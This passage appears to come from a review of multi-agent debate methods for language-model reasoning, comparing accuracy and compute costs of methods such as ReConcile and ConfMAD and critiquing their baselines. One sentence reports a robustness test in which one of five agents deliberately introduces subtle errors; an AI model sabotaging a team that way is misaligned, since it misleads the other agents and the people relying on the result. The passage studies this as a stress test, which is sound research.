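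The method might help most when some agents are unreliable. When one of the five agents deliberately introduced subtle errors, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6% with the training and 54.9% without it. But Tang and colleagues use "debate collapse" for any wrong outcome, including those that were wrong from the start, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures how many correct majorities the training preserved or how many corrections it prevented. They also don't report which models' answers prevailed, so their results for the mixed team are not evidence about the influence of model size.

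### Comparisons at equal cost

Methods that use more compute should have to beat other uses of the same compute. In the table below, a response is one answer from one agent, and an immediate vote is a vote on the initial answers.

| Method | Responses per question | Comparison with an immediate vote | Comparison with a single model at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReConcile* | 3 to 9 | Not among the main baselines | Yes, by average number of calls |
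| ConfMAD | 6 | Only indirectly, through the single-model scores | No, each model answered once |
| Diverse start and trained confidence | 30 | Yes, with 5 answers | No |
| Gated fusion | 4, each combining 3 samples | Partly, for the quality of the confidence scores | No |
| Stability training | 30 | No | No |

ConfMAD beat the average of the two models' individual accuracies in all eight rows of its table. That average can stand in for the accuracy of an immediate vote with random tie-breaking. A stronger baseline would pick the more confident of the two initial answers, using two responses instead of six.

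Counting responses understates the computation that discussion requires, because each revision prompt contains the other agents' reasoning. Training requires further computation. All the experiments for *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* took about 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors. These training methods also require access to a model's parameters, so people who can use a model only through a company's interface can't apply them.

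A fair comparison for a method that takes 30 responses would be a vote over 30 independent answers from the best model. Either could do better, because extra votes help only when the model's most common answer is right. When that answer is wrong, another model with different knowledge might correct it.
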